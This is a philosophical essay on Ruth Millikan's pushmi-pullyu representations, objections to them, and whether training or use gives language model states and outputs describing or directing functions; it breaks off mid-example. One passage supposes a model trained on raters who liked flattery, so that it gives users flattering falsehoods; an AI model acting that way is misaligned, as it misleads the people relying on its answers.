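# Ruth Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations and whether language model states describe, direct or do both

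## Millikan's 1995 account of representations that describe and direct at once

A pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR) is a single representation that describes how things are and at the same time directs its user to do something. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the term in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), borrowing it from the animal with a head at each end in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle books. On her account, PPRs came before beliefs, which are at fault when they don't match the facts, and desires, whose function is to change the facts. Beliefs and desires are later, more specialised forms. Philosophers usually start from these two, so a state that seems to both describe and direct looks like a belief and a desire joined together. Millikan's account belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive what a representation means from the functions of the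 mechanisms that make and use it.

The contrast between describing and directing goes back to a grocery list in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). As Millikan retells the example, the same list can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. Suppose butter is on the list but not in the bag. The shopper should go back for butter if the paper is a shopping list, but cross butter out if it is an inventory. A representation is directive when the world ought to match it, as with an order or a desire, and descriptive when it ought to match the world, as with a belief.

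According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe's own version has two lists, the shopper's and one that a detective writes while following the shopper around. Philosophers now call the difference between them one of "direction of fit". Millikan uses a single list, which makes it clearer that the difference lies in how people use the list and not in what is written on it. This allows for her thesis that some representations have both uses at once.

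### Proper function

Millikan takes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano the point that a mind can be directed at things that do not exist, so any theory of representation must explain how a representation can be wrong. A pattern of ink or nerve activity does not by itself determine what counts as a mistake. Millikan treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, and malfunction as failure to perform a proper function. The proper function of a type of thing is what it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts.

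A thing's function can differ from what it usually does. The eyeblink reflex goes off whenever an object comes too near the eye, and there may be many useless blinks for each one that keeps something out. The reflex's function is still to keep foreign matter out of the eye, because the few useful blinks are why it spread. Similarly, an alarm call can mean danger even if animals give it mostly at harmless shadows, so how often a signal is accurate does not by itself show what it means.

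Selection of genes is only one way for a function to arise. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2001) says that she once spoke informally of "biological functions", and that readers wrongly took her to mean that all such functions come from the selection of genes. Words and grammatical forms also have proper functions, and they pass from speaker to speaker. According to the 1995 paper, speakers keep using a form because it has often enough had the effect on hearers that they wanted, and hearers keep responding in the expected way because doing so often enough brings them knowledge or some other reward. The form survives as long as both benefit often enough. In Millikan's terms, the speaker is the producer of the representation and the hearer is its consumer, and each has adapted to the other. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when one mechanism in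 the brain forms a belief and another acts on it.

It is harder to explain how a thought that nobody has had before can have a proper function, since it has no history of reproduction. Millikan compares such thoughts to a chameleon's colouring. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal from predators by matching its colour to its surroundings. Any colouring the mechanism produces also has that function, even if no chameleon has ever been quite that colour. Beliefs and desires likewise get their functions from the mechanisms that form them, so even a desire to climb Mount Everest backward, which is Millikan's example, has a proper function.

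### How directing differs from describing

Millikan defines a directive representation as one whose proper function is to guide its consumer to produce its satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. She compares it to a blueprint. Desires fit the definition even though most may fail to bring about what is desired, and some could never do so. Nobody can square the circle, and wanting rain tomorrow does not help to bring it. As with the eyeblink, the function depends on the cases that explain why creatures have desires at all.

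Millikan defines a descriptive representation by a condition in the world rather than by another function like guiding. The condition must hold for the consumer, guided by the representation in the normal way, to do its own work as designed and not by luck. Her example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief may lead its owner to go to the closet on a wet day, or to conclude that Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. These and any other uses of the belief go as they should only if the umbrella is in the closet, and that common requirement is the content of the belief.

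So a representation is a directive because of what it is for, and a description because of what has to be true for its consumer to succeed. A single representation can meet both definitions. Millikan adds that content exists only relative to describing or directing, so one representation may have one content as a description and a different content as a directive. On a more familiar view, "the door is shut" is a neutral content that a mind then believes or wants. The philosopher Marc Artiga has since argued that a theory of this sort implies that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

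### The hen's food call

The plainest example is the call a hen makes to her brood when she finds food. Millikan begins by explaining why hens still make the call. It has brought chicks to food and so nourished them. She thinks it reasonable to assume that selection favoured the call for no other effect on chicks. On that assumption, the call is directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat".

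Running to the hen does a chick no good unless there is food where she is, so the call is also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now". This content concerns where the food is, while the directive content concerns what the chicks are to do, and the two can fail separately. If the hen calls over bare ground and every chick comes, the description is false but the directive has partly worked. The directive fails if the chicks ignore her when she calls over a heap of grain, even though the description is true.

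Millikan's second assumption is that the hen's food call connects directly with the chick's action, so that the chick's path varies with the place of the food without any deliberation. A cleverer animal might instead use practical inference, which combines a representation of fact with a representation of a goal in order to decide what to do. It would hear the call, form the belief that there is food over there, combine that belief with its desire to eat, and conclude that it should go. Both of Millikan's assumptions are empirical, and her verdict on the hen's call depends on them.

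She says the same is probably true of other bird calls, danger signals, the predator calls of vervet monkeys and the dance by which a honeybee shows its hive-mates where nectar is. The dance is a less clear case because an inner representation comes between the signal and the flight. Millikan cites evidence from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel that a bee carries a map of its surroundings in its head and that the dance leads it to mark the nectar on that map. She replies that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, then the mark is itself a PPR, and so is a dance whose only immediate function is to produce it. But she also reports in a footnote that a bee stays put if the dance places nectar where the bee has previously found a large body of water, so stored information evidently affects whether the bee goes. She does not pursue the point, but it suggests that a "direct"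 link between signal and action is a matter of degree.

Perception may work the same way. The psychologist James J. Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, which are opportunities for action, such as a gap to pass through or a branch to grasp. Millikan suggests that such percepts both describe the layout of a place and direct movement through it. Her argument for the directive half is that representing what an animal can do would be pointless unless the animal sometimes did it. This argument is hasty, because an animal might also represent a gap as passable to predict where a rival will run, and in that use the percept would only describe.

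### Why the double form comes first

Millikan argues that a PPR is more basic than a belief or a desire, and so is not a combination of the two. Pure descriptions and pure directives are useful to an animal only if it can combine them through practical inference. A PPR requires no such inference because it already joins a fact to an action. An animal could therefore use PPRs without being able to use beliefs or desires. Storing information that has no present use, or holding a goal without yet knowing how to reach it, takes more advanced abilities than running toward a call.

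Organisms often become more complex by turning one multipurpose structure into several dedicated ones, so Millikan expects beliefs and desires to have arisen later than inner PPRs. She also argues that if a PPR would serve some human purpose at least as well as a separate belief and desire, the first hypothesis should be that humans still use the PPR.

The argument about use is the stronger part of the account. It makes a good case that a creature incapable of practical inference could still have representations, and that these would have to be double-sided. The historical claim, that beliefs and desires developed out of PPRs, rests only on a general tendency of evolution. The prediction about humans is a starting assumption that evidence could overturn. Millikan kept the core of the view in later work. *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (Millikan 2002), a comment on a psychological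 theory of perception and action, again describes the most primitive representations as directed two ways at once.

### Intentions, imitation and social norms

Human intentions are Millikan's leading candidate for PPRs in thought, though she says only that they are "probably" an example. An intention is directive because it fulfills its function when the person does what she intends. Many philosophers also hold that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Millikan treats whether an intention includes a belief as a question about how brains work, though it would look like a question about the meaning of "intention" if beliefs and desires were the only basic states.

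Millikan argues from economy that intentions describe as well as direct. Suppose a woman has decided to spend June in Paris. Her brain already holds a representation of this, which guides what she does. She also needs to take the trip into account in her other plans, for instance when a friend invites her to a wedding in London that month. A second, purely descriptive copy would take up space and require extra machinery, so it would be better to reuse the existing representation. Unlike the hen's call, the intention has the same descriptive and directive content, namely that she spends June in Paris. A perceptual PPR turns differences in the surroundings into differences in action, while an intention turns differences in goals into differences in the future that the person expects. The weak point is the premise that people believe they will do what they intend, since people do seem to intend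 to give up smoking while doubting that they will manage it.

Millikan is more tentative about imitation. She suggests that one representation may both picture what the other is doing and direct the self to do likewise. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues had reported cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey is about to handle something in a particular way, such as picking up small pieces of food with its fingers, and when it sees another monkey do the same. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore had observed a forty-minute-old infant copying facial expressions. Marc Jeannerod had cited evidence that imagining a movement and making it partly involve the same area of the brain. These findings are compatible with Millikan's suggestion, but shared tissue doesn't establish it, because different patterns of activity within one region could do the describing and the directing.

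Millikan's other candidate in thought is the way people represent social norms. Some norms apply to everybody in a society, such as driving on the right or waiting in line. Others belong to a role, such as the norm that pupils, but not teachers, raise their hands to speak. Millikan proposes that in the unreflective parts of life, people grasp such norms through thoughts that do not separate what people do from what one must do. The thought of "what a teacher does" is both an expectation about teachers and, for a teacher, a guide to conduct. This helps people coordinate, because each person's behaviour and everyone else's expectations of it come from the same kind of thought. The mechanism would also pass on norms that coordinate nothing, and she thinks the rule against eating peas with one's fingers may be one. She calls these ideas speculations but insists that she is serious about them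 as a possible neural mechanism. She allows that modern people can also consider the two sides of a norm separately. The paper contains no experiment that tests the proposal.

### Sentences that do both

Millikan reasons that if thought contains PPRs, language should have some way to pass them on. English has no special grammatical form for this, which may be why the category has gone unnoticed. She believes that ordinary declarative sentences serve this purpose. Their function in most uses is to give hearers true beliefs, but they can also direct what hearers do. When a parent tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers", the function is to give the child a true expectation about what people do and to shape the child's conduct to match. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the form of a prediction, but its function is to give the soldier an intention directly, without a desire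 and reasoning in between. A line in a university catalogue, "Professors will hold office hours every day during registration week", informs the students and gives the professors an intention.

In Millikan's cases, describing and directing are both functions of the public linguistic form, which speakers keep using because it does both. This differs from conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be hinting that a window should be shut, but the hint depends on the speaker's purpose on that occasion.

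Performatives are sentences that speakers use to do what the sentences name, as in "I bid three diamonds". Millikan believes that many of them are PPRs, and after describing how they work she says so without qualification. Certain moves recognised by law and convention, such as casting a vote, restrict what may properly happen next. Since the physical form of a move is usually arbitrary, a person entitled to make it can often do so just by naming it. For example, a chess player who writes "I move my queen to Q5" in a letter thereby moves the queen.

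"The meeting is adjourned" shows how much one such sentence can carry. Suppose that the chair says it, nobody takes any notice, and the members debate three more motions. In one sense they have debated them after the adjournment, because the chair's words were enough to adjourn the meeting. In another sense the words seem to have been untrue. Millikan accounts for both reactions by finding three conditions in the sentence:

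- **A truth condition about the move.** The right person must utter the words at the right time. The chair did, so the meeting is adjourned whatever anybody does next.
- **A truth condition about the outcome.** The sentence also leads people to expect the proceedings to end, and that expectation is true only if they do end. Here they went on.
- **A directive condition.** The sentence has the function of getting the members to stop, and only their stopping fulfils it.

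The truth condition about the outcome and the directive condition have the same content, as with an intention.

Millikan's example of a road sign shows that identically worded sentences can differ in kind, depending on the patterns their makers are reproducing. Suppose a homeowner with no authority over his road puts up a notice reading "This road is legally closed". If he is modelling it on ordinary statements of fact, the notice only describes, and it is false. If he is modelling it on official notices, mistakenly believing that he has the right to close the road, it both describes and directs, though it is still false.

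Millikan is most cautious about thick concepts, such as rude or graceful, which seem to describe a thing and prescribe an attitude toward it. Some behaviour tends to produce a certain attitude in the members of a community, and this tendency is an objective property of the behaviour relative to that community. She suggests that calling a remark rude attributes such a property to it, while the function of the word is to produce the attitude in the hearer. The word keeps this function because hearers who witness the behaviour themselves tend to arrive at the same attitude. She presents the idea as speculation and hesitates to take a strong position, partly because she is unsure how to fit attitudes into a scheme that has only describing and directing in it. She thinks such terms are at least close relatives of PPRs.

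### Language models

Millikan does not discuss language models in the 1995 paper, although it appeared in a volume on AI, connectionism and philosophical psychology. A language model is a large neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and the network uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The model's task is to continue a fragment with the words most likely to follow, and *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) maintains that this description still holds after later training. In that later training, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and developers adjust the network to make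 the rewarded kinds of output more likely. Researchers disagree about whether any of this gives a model functions in the relevant sense. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, credits language models with a proper function that their designers intended, while Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, regards the purposes of present AI agents as imposed from outside. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions, and look for the answer partly in the models' internal representations. Researchers commonly study these representations with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. In steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction while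 the model is running and observe how its output changes.

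## Whether the category holds together, and how to tell describing from directing

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), Artiga argues that Millikan's theory implies that every representation both describes and directs. If so, classifying the hen's food call as a PPR is uninformative. One of his examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when danger approaches. Other beavers respond by escaping, which has been worth the effort only when there was danger. On Millikan's theory, the slap therefore describes danger. Its function is to make the other beavers escape, so it also directs them to do so. Artiga objects that the same reasoning applies to any representation, including ordinary beliefs and desires.

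### Artiga's argument

Artiga takes his premises from Millikan and the philosophers who follow her. In terms of producers and consumers, they are:

1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the state when a certain condition holds in the world. The consumer's function is to bring about certain effects.
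2. For any such state, (a) an explanation of how the consumer has succeeded in the past must mention some condition in the world, and (b) the state has the function of making the consumer bring about certain effects.
3. If 2a is true of a state, the state describes that condition.
4. If 2b is true of a state, the state directs the consumer to bring about those effects.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. The explanation in 2a is the least detailed one that suffices, so a state doesn't describe constant background conditions such as gravity. Since the premises are about what it is to be a representation, the conclusion covers all possible representations, not only actual ones.

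Artiga thinks this also removes the main reason for believing in PPRs. Their supporters hope to explain where orders and desires came from by saying that early representations both described and directed, and that these two functions later separated. If Artiga is right, the functions cannot separate, so a simpler view on which primitive representations only describe would explain just as much. He leaves open whether philosophers should give up PPRs or revise the theory.

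The obvious claim to challenge is 2b, because many representations seem to have no particular effect. The philosopher David Papineau had written that a state loses its imperative content once it is no longer devoted to specific behaviour. Artiga answers by imagining beavers that respond to the slap in different ways: some hide, some run, some guard the burrow, some go to attack the predator and some stop to think. The slap still describes danger, because danger made all these responses useful. But we can identify danger as the common condition only after settling which responses count. Artiga concludes that the slap has the function of producing that set of responses, so 2b still holds.

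This answer is too hasty, because a state's effects can help settle what it describes even if the state doesn't guide anyone toward them. In Millikan's example of a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, what someone does with the belief depends on what she wants. An instruction to do whatever suits her wishes gives no guidance until those wishes are known.

Artiga also considers limiting PPRs to "basic" representations. He replies that supporters would need an objective property that separates basic representations from the rest and explains why their content differs. This property would also have to fit Millikan's more sophisticated examples, such as the remark about eating peas. One candidate is the ability to lead to action without a separate representation of a goal.

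### Two replies

In a short comment, which the philosophy index PhilPeople dates to 2021, Millikan objects that the argument rests on misunderstandings and leaves out features of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion. One feature that counts against premise 4 is in her 1995 definition of a directive, which concerns only the representation's own satisfaction condition. Premise 4 drops this restriction and counts any effect that the representation has the function of producing. Staying dry may be an effect of the umbrella belief, but it isn't what the belief represents.

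Artiga could respond that a directive's satisfaction condition is the effect it has the function of producing, so the restriction adds nothing. Millikan therefore needs an independent way to say which effects count. Her treatment of the hen's call suggests that differences between directives should correspond to differences between outcomes, as when a call from a different place sends the chick to a different place. The belief that the umbrella is in the car has no such correspondence by itself, because someone who holds it will go to the car if she wants the umbrella and stay away if she is avoiding it. On this reading, premise 4 is false, and Millikan's theory allows for representations that only describe.

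Millikan has more difficulty making room for representations that only direct. A desire to keep dry may lead someone to fetch an umbrella, wait for a bus or stay at home, and no single fact about umbrellas or buses has to hold in all these cases, which suggests that the desire describes nothing. But Millikan also holds that the mechanisms that form desires work properly when they produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the organism. Thirst serves its function only if the body is short of water, so by her own account of description, thirst seems to describe the body as short of water. She could accept that thirst is a pushmi-pullyu representation, but similar reasoning would give every desire a descriptive content such as "this would be good for me". To prevent this, she needs a reason for treating the benefit as a background condition, like gravity, rather than as part of what the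 desire describes.

A supporter of PPRs could also accept all of Artiga's argument about what Millikan's theory implies, but reject premise 1, which defines representation by the functions of producers and consumers. Some organisms fit their behaviour to differences in their surroundings without making any inference. That needs explaining whichever theory of content is correct, and a state that joins a fact to an action would explain it. If teleosemantics implies that all representations are like this, the supporter can reply that teleosemantics is at fault.

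The defence separates the category from Millikan's theory, but it also narrows the category. It supports PPRs only where no inference could play the same role, which leaves most of Millikan's human examples without support. It also gives a stricter meaning to her claim that a PPR is not a conjunction. If an animal can take "there is food over there" out of a state and use it alone in another inference, the state has two parts and is not a PPR. Human intentions are a hard case for this test. The woman who plans to spend June in Paris uses that plan as a premise in making other plans, but because it describes and directs the same thing, she can use the whole plan without separating a descriptive part from it.

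Artiga's simpler view remains a rival. A chick might have a state that only describes where the food is, along with a nervous system that makes the chick run there. A supporter of PPRs has to explain what calling that state a directive as well would add.

### When a cause of behaviour is a representation

The philosopher William Ramsey calls the task of saying what a state must do in a system to count as a representation the "job description challenge". Philosophers have mostly discussed it with descriptive examples, but Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies it to states that shape behaviour. Many things cause behaviour without representing it, and Ward calls these causes triggers. For example, the heart's contractions make the blood distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say that they command the blood to do so.

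On her account, a state that shapes behaviour is a directive representation if and only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Her main example is a state that leads a monkey to grasp an object. It occurs in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain involved in preparing movements. The same state can produce different finger and arm movements, depending on where the hand starts and whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. She contrasts it with the firing of a spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. The motoneuron is a trigger because it can make the muscle contract in only one way, by firing and releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle. An ordinary causal explanation covers everything the motoneuron does, whereas the content "grasp" helps to explain how the monkey gets the same result in changing conditions.

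The state must also make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in what happens. States of the cerebellum that keep a person upright contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they also contribute to many other actions. The state must be able to produce the outcome in other ways, even if it never has. A state that has always produced the same grasp meets this requirement if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

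The weak point of the test is how to count behaviours. A motoneuron meets its muscle at several places, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If each of these counts as a separate behaviour, the motoneuron and the heart become representations after all. Ward sketches two replies. In the first, which differences matter depends on the purpose of the explanation, but then the same state could be a representation for one researcher and not for another. In the second, two behaviours count as different only if the consumer of the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this may be circular.

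Ward counts the honeybee's dance as a directive representation because it can bring a bee to a particular place by whatever flight the wind requires. She doesn't discuss the hen's call, but by the same reasoning it would be directive if a chick will run straight to the hen over open ground and go around a log when one is in the way. If the call only set off a fixed run of a few steps, it would be a trigger. To tell which it is, someone would have to put a log between the chick and the hen, because the chick could behave the same way in either case in an empty yard.

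This flexibility is compatible with Millikan's requirement that the call connect directly with action. The chick needs to perceive the log, but that affects only its route. It doesn't need a separate goal to determine where it goes. The simplest of Millikan's cases are less likely to pass the test. Artiga quotes a 2004 passage in which Millikan finds PPRs even among the chemical messengers in animals' bodies. Many of these can probably produce their effect in only one way, so Ward would call them triggers. Ward also endorses the view that using directive representations takes more sophistication than using descriptive ones. If that is right, some purely descriptive representations may have come before the first PPRs, whereas Millikan thinks PPRs came first.

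### Measuring the two sides of a signal

Ward's emphasis on flexibility seems to conflict with another tradition, which treats a tight link between signal and behaviour as the mark of a directive. This tradition uses signalling games, models that go back to the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Several philosophers have suggested that a signal is imperative if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and indicative if the receiver deliberates. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply such a model to signals within a single organism and conclude that pain mostly directs. The idea has some intuitive appeal, because pain tends to make an animal protect the injured part whether the injury is a burn, a cut or a sprain.

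Information theory provides a way to put numbers on the two links. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning Y. For two equally likely possibilities, H(X) is 1 bit. One can then compare the information between world and signal with the information between signal and act. The simplified example below does not come from Martínez and Klein. Food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the hen has one call for each side.

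| Case | Information between food and call | Information between call and act |
|---|---|---|
| The call is always right and the chick always follows it | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The call is always right, but the chick is sated half the time and stays put | 1 bit | 0.5 bit |
| The call is right 75% of the time and the chick always follows it | about 0.19 bit | 1 bit |

In the second case, we can tell which call the hen gave if the chick moves, but we learn nothing about the call if the chick stays put, so the average uncertainty about the call is 0.5 bit. In the third case, hearing the call leaves odds of three to one about where the food is. That is an uncertainty of about 0.81 bit, so the call has removed only 0.19 bit.

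The measure fits Ward's test better than it first appears. If the chick sometimes goes round the log and sometimes over it, the call still carries 1 bit of information about which side the chick ends up on. Ward herself suggests that the tight link to behaviour these theorists speak of could mean a link to an outcome that different movements can produce.

These numbers alone do not show what a signal is for. A hen's poor eyesight does not turn her call from a description into an order, yet the numbers make the second call look mostly descriptive and the third mostly directive. The measure can also miss an influence completely. Suppose hungry chicks always go toward the food, chicks avoiding their siblings always go the other way, and the two are equally common. The call then carries 0 bits about which way a chick goes, although the call and the chick's state together determine the direction.

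A high number can also be misleading. The chick might see the food and ignore the hen, and then call and movement would match perfectly even though the call had no effect. This could be ruled out if the chick also came to a recorded call played where there was no food, but an effect of the call is not necessarily its function. A hawk that hunts by sound might follow every call. The call would then carry as much information about the hawk's path as about the chick's, even though attracting hawks is not why hens call.

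A measure of a signal's function has to account for why the signal persists. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao define "functional content" by the degree to which different states of the world help to keep senders and receivers using a signal. On this approach, as on Millikan's, food can be part of what the hen's call means even if she often calls when there is none. The philosophers Mann and Pain likewise distinguish natural covariance, which exists whether or not anything uses it, from a mapping that depends on functions. Correlation is still useful evidence, since a call that was never correlated with food could hardly have survived by leading chicks to it.

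### Three questions to ask of a state

The disputes suggest three questions for deciding whether a state describes, directs or does both:

- **What must be true for its use to succeed?** If the consumer's different uses of the state all depend on the same condition, the state describes that condition. Frequent errors don't count against this, but constant background conditions such as gravity should be left out.
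- **What outcome does it bring about?** A directive has the function of producing a particular outcome. Changing the conditions shows whether the system can still reach that outcome by behaving differently. If it always makes the same movement regardless, the state may only be a trigger.
- **Does it reach action only by combining with other states?** A belief needs a goal and a desire needs facts, while a PPR needs neither. Hunger that merely switches a response on or off does not count as a separate goal. Artiga, citing Millikan, accepts that a rat which presses a lever at a light only when hungry is still using a PPR. It would be different if the rat's goal decided what it did about the light, as with the chick that goes toward the food or away from it.

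## Whether training gives a model's states functions, and what its outputs do

These questions make sense only for something that has functions. A hen's call has functions because calling helped earlier hens feed their chicks. Language models have no such ancestry, and philosophers disagree about whether a model's functions come from its training, from how people use it, or, for its outputs, from the public language it writes in.

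### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a model roughly what natural selection does for an organism. In pretraining, gradient descent repeatedly and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the loss, a measure of prediction error. Weights that help lower the loss tend to persist, and on this view helping to lower it is their function. Unlike mutations, these changes aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that both processes create a standard of normal and abnormal functioning.

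A model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, but its activations last only for a single computation, and many are new. Millikan's chameleon example, which Goldstein and Levinstein don't mention, suggests how a new activation could have a function. It would get one from the weights that produce it, as a new skin pattern gets one from the mechanism in the chameleon's skin.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. The first condition is easier to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written (the example is from the paper's first version, Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023). A model that learns from human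 text is connected to things in the world in the same way.

The second condition depends on what training selects for, and pretraining scores only text prediction. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would plausibly predict that language well, so good prediction alone doesn't show that a model has any function concerning the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that the activations of pretrained models represent statistics on which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the later training toward preferred outputs, then redirects those activations toward what humans believe.

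The conclusion about pretraining doesn't follow from the scoring rule alone. Natural selection also has a single criterion, reproduction, yet a frog's brain represents flies because catching flies helped frogs reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model could represent the world to help it predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), consider it a real possibility that models represent which sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts.

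The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might find information that the model never uses, they also edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the board determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text depends on what its writers believed, so a state that helps to predict medical writing might track medical opinion rather than disease. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore make only a tentative claim for pretraining, and think it most plausible in formal domains such as games.

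Their main argument is that developers fine-tune chatbots to be accurate, among other things, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. But human raters reward the answers they believe. If the raters share a mistake about a drug, a state that tracks their opinion earns more reward than one that tracks the drug's effects. By Millikan's own test, the condition for the state's success was then a fact about the raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, adds that teleosemantics earned its credibility with organisms that selection had shaped for tasks like feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force where the standard is linguistic adequacy.

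This objection is strong when people's opinions decide the score. It is much weaker when a program does, for instance by running the code a model has written, because success then depends on how the code behaves. Grindrod separately doubts that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models such as GPT-3 were impressive without it. That was a fair point about GPT-3, but Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

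All of this concerns states that have the function of carrying information, which would make them descriptive. Coelho Mollo and Millière come closest to directive states when they discuss robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and bodily states with actions. They suggest that training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help select actions that bring about a particular result. They don't mention PPRs, but a state that training preserved because it both registered where a cup was and guided the hand there would be much like the percepts Millikan describes.

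### Functions from use

Iwan Williams offered an alternative in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). On this account, a system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function. If a component contributes by carrying information about dates, it misrepresents when it gets a date wrong.

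Hurshman argued in 2024 that engineers' intentions can't give functions to components that the engineers don't understand. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. Williams argues that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted. Williams also argues that deployment functions suit the aims of researchers who study the insides of models. These researchers mostly want to explain and improve performance on present tasks, which may differ from the training tasks.

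The drawback is that a state's function can change when a company finds a new customer, even if the model stays the same. The two accounts can also differ on what counts as a fault. Suppose that raters liked flattery, so training produced a state that tracks what the user wants to hear. A company now deploys the model to answer factual questions. When the state leads to a flattering falsehood, it is doing what training selected it for. On Williams's account, it is contributing nothing to the model's function, and the model is failing. Williams's account fits what the company means by a defect, but only the training history explains why the state is there. Millikan defines proper function by what explains a thing's persistence, so the history matters more when applying her categories.

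### Functions from the public language

Grindrod thinks we should look to theories of language before theories of mind to find out whether a model's outputs mean anything. He adopts Millikan's account of public language, on which the function of the declarative form is to produce true beliefs in hearers and the function of the imperative form is to produce compliance. On this account, a use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why it appeared again on that occasion. If an ant happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, the words aren't meaningful, because their functions don't help explain why they appeared. Grindrod argues that the functions of words do help explain why a language model produces them, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use them. A bigram model's analysis is too shallow for this, because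 it chooses each word by looking only at the one before.

If Grindrod is right, a model's sentence "The valve is open" describes and its sentence "Close the valve" directs, whatever its activations represent. However, his test may be too permissive. A parrot repeats its owner's greeting, and the owner uses the greeting because of what it does for people, so the greeting's function also helps explain the parrot's squawk. Sensitivity to the reasons for using a word comes in degrees, and it is unclear how much of it meaning requires. Grindrod grants that a word's function explains a model's output in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past usage. He also leaves open what determines the reference of a word like "that", which often seems to depend on a speaker's intention or gesture.

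Grindrod also gives little weight to the speaker's side of Millikan's account. On that account, speakers keep using a form because of its effects on hearers, but a pretrained model's wording doesn't depend on how any reader responds to it. Reward training adds something like this dependence, since a wording becomes more common if raters respond well to it. Fine-tuning may therefore matter more to Grindrod's argument than he allows.

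### From forecast to act

None of these philosophers applies Millikan's category to a model's output probabilities, so this analysis extends her definitions to a simplified case. Suppose a model must continue the words "I will now run the" and gives "tests" a probability of 0.7, "build" 0.2 and "script" 0.1.

In pretraining, the model predicts a next word that somebody has already written. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the model gives "tests" 70%, "build" 20% and "script" 10%, the loss is about 0.5 bits if the word is "tests", 2.3 if it is "build" and 3.3 if it is "script". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue such texts with each word. The distribution is therefore a forecast, and it is wrong if it doesn't match what people write. It also doesn't affect the text, because the model predicts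 each later word from the author's words, whatever it predicted earlier.

When people use the model to write, no author has already written the next word. A program called a sampler picks a token, often at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text, which becomes the model's next input. If the sampler picks "build", the text continues from there. The 0.7 is now the chance that the system itself will write "tests".

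The model's output distribution can be seen as a single vehicle with two successive uses, like a detective's record of someone's purchases that another person later uses as a shopping list. On that view it is not a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR). But there is also a case for calling it one, because the sampler produces text that reads like a person's only if the forecast was about right. This single use therefore depends on a fact and also brings about an act, as the hen's call does. Whether the distribution is a PPR depends on whether bringing about the act is one of its functions or merely something people do with it. If functions come from deployment, it is a function, because people deploy the model to write. If they come from training, it isn't one yet, because pretraining never selected the distribution for what a sampler did with it.

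Reward training changes what the distribution is selected for. The scores now go to whole answers that the model and sampler have written, and no longer to predictions of someone else's text. Suppose that answers continuing with "tests" score 1 and all others score 0:

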